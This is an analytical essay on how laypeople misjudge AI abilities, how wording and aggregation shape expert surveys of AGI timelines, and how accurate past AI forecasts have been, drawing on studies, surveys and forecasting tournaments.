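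The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. People did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds and then used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, the small model identified the pair that had about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This showed that people generalize in consistent ways.

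These consistent inferences were often wrong. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 language model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about how much of each extra $100 of income people save. Respondents who saw a correct answer to that question became more confident that the model could solve

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)).

The first bracket equals 3 and the second equals −6, so the answer is −3, but Llama-2 got it wrong. The respondents' inference would have been sound for a person, because hardly anyone learns economics before arithmetic. A language model learns both from text, in no such order, so it can learn economics without becoming reliable at arithmetic. Similarly, the model correctly stated that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy, but failed a question about whether two acts were clearly wrong: stabbing someone and taking away a child's games as a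 punishment.

In a side test with 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted those of language models. When respondents were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person than from a language model. This fits Brooks's warning against judging machines as people judge each other, since language models lack the familiar combinations of abilities that people have. But the test was small and covered only two subjects.

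People do not necessarily judge a better model more accurately. The researchers used their data to simulate users who rely on a model only when they are at least 99% sure that it will be right. GPT-4 came last of eight models on a measure of how well these users' beliefs matched the model's answers, although it came first when users needed to be only 50% sure. The gap at 99% was small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392, but it suggests that people's trust in a capable model can grow faster than the model's reliability.

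### Human difficulty as a guide

People also seem to apply the easy/hard assumption described earlier, that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its mistakes were almost unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

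The researchers then asked 222 people to estimate the chance that a random person had answered a question correctly, and 911 people to do the same for ChatGPT. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right, but participants overrated it on questions that people find easy and underrated it on hard ones. Their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a question, although ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed.

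The same assumption affects what people learn from a single success or failure. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 10%. A teacher reads one answer and at first thinks either student is equally likely to have written it. The table shows the probability that the strong student wrote it, once the teacher knows how hard the question was and whether the answer is right.

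| The answer | Chance that the strong student wrote it |
|---|---|
| Easy question, wrong | 9% |
| Hard question, wrong | 31% |
| Easy question, right | 55% |
| Hard question, right | 86% |

Easy failures and hard successes are the most informative about students, and participants treated them as the most informative about ChatGPT too. Their estimates fell more after an easy failure than after a hard one, and rose more after a hard success than after an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the mistake with a number λ between 0 and 1:

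perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The parameter λ measures how far a person makes the mistake of judging an AI as they would judge another person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A person with a high λ can err in either direction, depending on what they see. For example, ChatGPT passed a business school exam but could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Such a person would overestimate ChatGPT if they had heard only about the exam and underestimate it if they had heard only about the miscount.

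The researchers found a related effect outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real answers that missed the point of the question. All were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the participants who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. The chatbot is usually accurate, so its strange mistakes were a poor reason to avoid it.

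A more recent experiment tested whether people value an AI tool less after seeing it fail on easy tasks than on hard ones, and did not find the expected effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. More mistakes lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21. But participants who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that chance could explain.

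These participants had seen the tool do the same kind of task they were bidding on, so they had less need to guess from how hard the task is for humans. However, easy mistakes lowered participants' opinion of how useful AI is to them in general more than hard ones did. An exploratory analysis also suggested that easy mistakes might put off people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Nobody has seen AGI, so people who estimate how far off it is must generalize much further than these participants did when they bid.

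### Anthropomorphism as the cause

Researchers often attribute such results to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the subject, says that fluent conversation makes this tendency harder to resist and that decades of science fiction have reinforced it. People who think of an AI as a kind of person have reason to expect it to find the same things easy and hard as they do.

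Dreyfuss and Raux tested this explanation by changing how they presented the AI. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices with feedback before settling on a policy. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, while the other 58 dealt with a nameless "black box". In the chatbot group, 34% ended up giving every question to the AI and 55% found the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. The groups were small, but the experiment is direct evidence that a humanlike presentation can cause misjudgements.

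People also expect AI to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, would choose for a human user, and earned a bonus if they were close. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individual participants also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate, so experience alone may not correct the error.

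In the trivia experiment, however, participants who thought they had done badly on a set of questions also lowered their estimates for another person, but hardly changed them for an AI. Together, the experiments suggest that many people expect a machine to be more able than they are, but to find the same things hard and want the same things.

AI experts may also anthropomorphize AI. *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) draws on a psychological theory that people use their knowledge of human beings to explain things they do not understand, especially when they are lonely or need to feel competent. This theory may apply to AI experts because they work with systems that are hard to understand, and their careers depend on showing that they understand them.

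Altmeyer and colleagues also tried to show how easy it is to read too much into a result. In 2023, researchers reported recovering a map of the world from the internal activity of a language model, which many people on social media took as a sign of understanding. Altmeyer and colleagues fed rough map coordinates and many random numbers into a small, untrained network and could still recover a rough map. They also tested a model trained on statements by the US central bank, using its internal activity to predict inflation. Predicted inflation rose when the model was given made-up sentences about growing numbers of birds. These results are a good reason to distrust this kind of evidence, but they do not measure how often experts misread it, or whether anthropomorphism is to blame when they do.

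### When Swedes expect AGI

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey in 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether they thought AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, chose a time period. The development closest to AGI was computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans.

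| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

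Most respondents said AGI would never happen, and nearly half of those who did expect it said it would arrive within ten years. Only 5.4% chose more than 20 years, although that is what respondents expected according to the paper's summary. The public therefore seems divided between a large group that rules AGI out and a smaller one that expects it fairly soon.

The 71.6% figure does not measure how sure these people were. The survey allowed only "will" or "will not", so someone who thought AGI had a 40% chance of ever arriving would have had to choose "will not". The wording probably affected the answers too. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers give much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

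More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. This is odd if superintelligence means being better than people at everything. One possible explanation is that people think of superintelligence as extreme cleverness, which a machine could have without being able to care for a patient or repair a roof. Respondents were not asked what they meant by the term.

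Education, gender, age and self-rated knowledge of AI did not significantly predict when respondents thought machines would be able to do all jobs. Older people expected mass unemployment and superintelligence somewhat sooner, and people who said they knew more about AI expected superintelligence somewhat later, but these correlations were all weaker than 0.2. Education predicted attitudes toward AI much better than it predicted these forecasts. Respondents with higher education had about 2.6 times the odds of belonging to a generally optimistic group rather than a skeptical one.

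A respondent's dates for other developments were also a much better guide. Dates for all jobs had a correlation of 0.70 with dates for superintelligence, and of 0.43 even with dates for medical breakthroughs. People may have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it to every question. Some respondents may also have just ticked similar boxes each time.

### From present ability to a date

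The experiments measured what people believe about AI's present abilities and choices, not when they expect AGI to arrive. The Swedish survey collected predicted dates but not people's ideas of intelligence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to covering both, since it surveyed the public and AI researchers about particular abilities, such as writing a bestseller or developing a scientific theory, but its main subject is whether AI systems can have experiences. The claim that informal conceptions of intelligence affect the public's timelines is therefore an inference.

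The inference is plausible because believing in one general ability can change a forecast substantially. Suppose someone thinks that AGI requires ten abilities and that each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The chance of AGI by then is 90% if they believe the ten always arrive together, but about 35% (0.9^10) if they believe each arrives independently. Participants in the trivia experiment overestimated how closely an AI's abilities were related, and the same error in a forecast like this would make early AGI seem too likely. The effect of projecting human difficulty onto AI is harder to predict, since it depends on whether people have heard more about AI succeeding at hard tasks or failing at easy ones.

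People may also get their dates for AGI from other sources. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the public relies on metaphors, "folk theories" and cues from prominent people to make sense of AI. They think that even experts disagree about AI's long-term effects largely because of non-technical assumptions, such as those about how technology develops.

An experiment could test whether people's ideas of intelligence affect their AGI timelines. Researchers could ask participants how closely they think an AI's abilities are related, show half of them an AI succeeding at a hard task and the other half an AI failing at an easy one, and then ask everyone for the probability of AGI by each of several years. If ideas of intelligence do affect timelines, the group that saw the success should give higher probabilities for the early years, and the difference between the groups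 should be largest among people who believe in a single general ability.

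## How much do experts' dates depend on the question they are asked?

The wording of the question changes AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Since 2016, a research project called AI Impacts has surveyed them four times about when machines will outperform people at everything, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. Their answers vary this much even though they know much more than the public about how AI systems work and might be expected to have firmer ideas of what machines still lack.

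### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its surveys. It used two conferences until 2022 and has used six venues since then. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it found email addresses for 92% of these researchers. It compared paying people with not paying them in a pilot of about 2,000, then offered everyone $50. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022.

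The latest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations (10%) and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them, excluding people invited by mistake.

Low response rates are common in surveys of this kind. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the two original conferences in 2019, 524 of 2,652 took part, or about 20%. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To reduce that risk, AI Impacts kept the topic vague in its invitations, and in 2023 it also compared respondents with non-respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys and reports no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought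 extensively about when AI will become smarter than people, so enthusiasts don't dominate the surveys, but most respondents gave dates for an event they had not thought about extensively.

The AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the surveys draw on. These researchers see the strongest models first. If that makes them expect human-level AI sooner, the surveys' dates are too late to represent the field as a whole.

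### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts describes human-level AI in two ways and asks each respondent about only one. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines, without human help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could be built to meet the same standard in every occupation. AI Impacts tells both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both events are harder to reach than AGI on most definitions, because machines have to beat people on cost as well as quality, and physical work counts.

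The table shows when each survey's combined forecast reaches 50%. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and include everyone who took part, not only those who answered these questions.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
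| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

Experts' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in the latest survey. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

The gap between the two columns is puzzling, because FAOL should arrive with HLMI or very soon afterwards. A nurse's job consists of tasks, such as taking blood, noticing that a patient looks worse, calming a frightened relative and deciding what to do next. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do all of these, and nursing would be automatable, as would any other occupation. FAOL could even come first, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

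Each respondent dated only one of the two events, so none contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions before reading the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half the respondents give the number of years until the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability that it will happen within specified numbers of years. Someone with a definite timeline could use the same probability curve to answer both versions.

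Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and published the raw answers. These were the medians:

| What respondents had to give | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
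| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. When Grace and colleagues combined all the answers, the time to a 50% chance was again twice as long for the second group, at 34 years compared with 17. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed an effect in the same direction.

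The two wording effects add up. Among researchers asked to name a year for HLMI, the median answer for a 90% chance was 50 years (2073). Among those asked for the probability of FAOL within 50 years, the median answer was 10%. The median answers from AI researchers in 2023 therefore implied either a 90% or a 10% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2073, depending on the wording.

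Wording also affects how confident the researchers seem. The median answers for 10% and 90% form a rough 80% interval (rough because the two medians may not come from the same person), which runs from 2028 to 2073 for HLMI and from 2063 to 2123 for FAOL. The HLMI interval is wide and starts almost immediately, much like that of the hypothetical forecaster B earlier. The FAOL interval is nearly the same as that of C, who had almost ruled out AGI before 2060. Replacing "task" with "occupation" is enough to make an uncertain group of experts seem almost sure that AGI is at least forty years away.

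These effects matter less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts has kept almost all its questions the same. Even the later of the two 2023 figures for HLMI, 34 years, was below the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, although it is hard to say what date they expected.

### From individual answers to one date

No respondent gave the answer "2047". It comes from a calculation with two steps, and each step involves a choice.

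In the first step, AI Impacts turns each person's three answers into a full probability distribution over years. It uses the gamma distribution, in which the probability density at *t* years after the survey is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

The number *k* sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches or compresses it. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer fits the curve to the three answers by finding the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors in probability. The curve starts at the date of the survey and has a long tail to the right. Using this curve means assuming that HLMI will arrive eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

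A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the fitted curve sometimes matched two answers but missed the third. For example, one respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. These errors largely canceled out, and the combined forecast barely changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

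The second step, combining the curves, matters much more. For each year, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all the respondents' curves, and the 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 97%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 39%, which isn't close to any of their answers. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of respondents who gave FAOL almost no chance and another who were almost certain of it. The published date of 2116 is therefore partly the result of averaging two confident groups, and few researchers may have thought that FAOL was about as likely as not by then.

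Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the mean answer for even odds of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give more weight to extreme probabilities, but it breaks down when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did.

Adamczewski preferred the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he thought both describe the same event. The table compares his result with his reconstruction of the original method, which gives an FAOL date of 2110 rather than 2116.

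| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast looks the most confident of the three, with only 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and almost 800 for FAOL alone. Yet it includes all the disagreement between the two groups. The median produces a narrower curve because it gives no extra weight to a minority with extreme views, not because the experts know more. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median improves on the mean. He is much surer that anyone presenting the results should show how widely the experts differ. In the pooled answers, a quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

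The way results are presented also affects what the public hears. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those mentioned only the HLMI result. Readers of those six would have learned that experts expected machines to outperform people at everything by about 2047, but not that a slightly different question gave a date in the next century.

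### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the HLMI and FAOL dates are so far apart. They mention that only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about FAOL might have allowed for wars or other disasters that stop research.

Possible disruption could explain part of the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), but probably not most of it. In the mean forecast, FAOL has a 20% chance of arriving by 2051, while HLMI has a chance above 50%. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to think there was about a 60% chance that something would prevent full automation by then. By 2110, the chances are 50% and 80%, which would still require a more than one-in-three chance of disruption.

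A more likely reason is that people picture tasks and occupations differently. "Task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as translating a page or fixing a bug, which is also what AI researchers build benchmarks from. "Occupation" suggests a whole working life, with physical skills, responsibility for mistakes and awkward customers. The order of the questions encourages this. Before respondents date FAOL, they consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then have to think of an occupation that will be among the last to become automatable, so they have a hard case in mind when they answer. Respondents who date HLMI get no such prompt, though "every task" includes everything the last human workers would be doing. AI Impacts could test this explanation by having the HLMI respondents name the hardest task first.

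On this explanation, researchers may have a fairly settled idea of machine intelligence that they built from research problems and never fully connected to human work. Another result from the 2023 survey fits this. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it. At that rate, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for FAOL. When researchers think about HLMI, they may be imagining the completion of their field's current projects. If so, the 2047 date would be too early for HLMI as literally defined.

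Respondents may also have read FAOL as a forecast of what employers will do. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without jobs, which laws, trade unions and customers could delay. If so, the FAOL dates are weak evidence about researchers' ideas of intelligence, which could be settled, and the HLMI dates are a better guide to what they think machines will be able to do. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some probably missed that instruction, but a great many would have had to miss it to move the date by 69 years.

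Neither explanation accounts for why answers differ when respondents are asked for a year rather than a probability. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so they should have pictured the same thing and made the same mistakes about adoption. The simplest explanation is that many respondents have no timeline in mind and produce one when they see the question. A person asked when HLMI will have even odds of existing may say in 20 years because that sounds reasonable. The same person, asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years, may give a modest probability because the event seems so dramatic. As Adamczewski remarks, a purist might call expert opinion on this subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

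Answers of this kind can still be informative, because the average of many rough guesses is often more accurate than most of them, and these researchers know what their systems fail at. But impressions alone would not explain why the occupation dates are later in every survey, so people's different pictures of tasks and jobs probably matter as well. A vague idea of machine intelligence would allow both effects, because respondents could take from the question whatever picture or scale their idea lacks.

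Training in AI does not seem to give researchers a common view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. In the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on AI papers directly about what machines lack, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. This definition is much less demanding than that of HLMI, and 22.3% of respondents said that such a system already exists. Another 43.7% expected one within five years, yet 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.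 These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have believed both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or will within five years. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to compare with the AI Impacts surveys, but it shows that some researchers who think an essential ingredient is missing still forecast an early date, perhaps because they expect someone to find it soon.

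## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The dates AI researchers give for artificial general intelligence change with the wording of the question, and nobody can check them until the dates arrive. Older forecasts and forecasts of smaller steps are easier to judge. Several AI pioneers wrongly expected machines to match people within a generation. In the 2020s, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress.

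### The early forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both predictions were decades early. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1985, when Simon's twenty years ended, no machine could replace a cleaner or a receptionist.

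The field was optimistic from the start. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organizers expected ten people working for two months to make a significant advance in areas such as language, self-improvement and creativity.

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their forecasts. With Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems in logic, which most people find difficult. Anyone who assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines would have thought the program had already done much of the difficult part of building an intelligent machine. That assumption may explain the early dates, though ambition and the need for funding could too.

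These forecasts are also famous partly because they failed, so they don't show what the whole field believed. The computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a larger database, with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The study therefore covers when people expected AGI but not how sure they were.

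Predictions most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

Forecasts that cluster at a constant distance are suspicious, because an event with a fixed date gets a year closer every year. Forecasters who keep placing AI twenty years away may be choosing a distance that feels right. One popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for the prediction to fail during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The data did not support this theory, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could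 check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. The finding would have suggested that knowing about AI does not help people forecast it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" meant an appeal to expert intuition. As a result, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and several others counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

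Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The numbers in each group are small and don't show which group is right.

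The cluster remained after the correction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that, apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions are spread over similar distances into the future. It treats this as weak evidence that new information had little effect on the forecasts. The sample may also be biased, since someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away has little reason to publish a date.

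Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. According to research on expertise, experts do best when they repeat a task many times and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of AGI get neither advantage, though those who forecast smaller steps in AI get a little of both.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One early set of such forecasts did well. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, it also asked them about particular milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers in 2023 and praised the researchers for expecting AI to be writing high school history essays by about then. The only milestone that fell outside their 90% intervals was beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had not yet done. The test was lenient, however, because a milestone that AI has not reached cannot count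 as a miss until its interval has ended.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. The other 89 were experts, many of them on particular threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams, which eventually mixed the two groups. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

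Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. According to the organizers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds even among the most active participants.

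The tournament had 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes that AI went on to achieve. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

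| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of these results probably would not happen, and the superforecasters were much more confident of this. When the four forecasts are scored as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

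The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30.

Across all the resolved questions, including those on energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A typical member of either group was less accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

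The superforecasters may have done worse on AI because they start from how often similar things have happened. This method usually works well, but there was little precedent for a computer program going from weak school mathematics to an Olympiad gold medal in a few years. The experts had seen more of what the new language models could do, which probably helped, but they too gave the gold medal less than a 10% chance.

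### Benchmarks and their surroundings

Forecasts on Metaculus have been similarly mixed. An analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy examined a prize tournament there and found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. They seem to have expected the effort behind AI to grow faster than it did, but to produce less progress.

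Metaculus users were also too sure of their numerical forecasts. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* compared the answers to 16 resolved questions with the ranges that forecasters had thought 50% likely to contain them. If the forecasters had been well calibrated, about eight answers would have fallen inside the ranges, but only two did. Well-calibrated forecasters would do that badly about once in 480 attempts if the questions were independent. The questions probably were not independent, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would otherwise be.

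More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted events up to the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which made them much more bullish than AI researchers in general.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
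|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

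The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% while the survey was still open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast from respondents who had not yet heard about it. Respondents who answered later raised their forecasts.

Even this unusually bullish group expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that if respondents had tripled the correct figure, they would have predicted $19.2 billion, which was still far too low. However, they overestimated growth in public concern, which hardly rose.

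### Todd's scoring of the past 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He found leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, because events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

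Todd included his own forecasts, several of which he made in August 2025 for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, an ongoing survey. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's.

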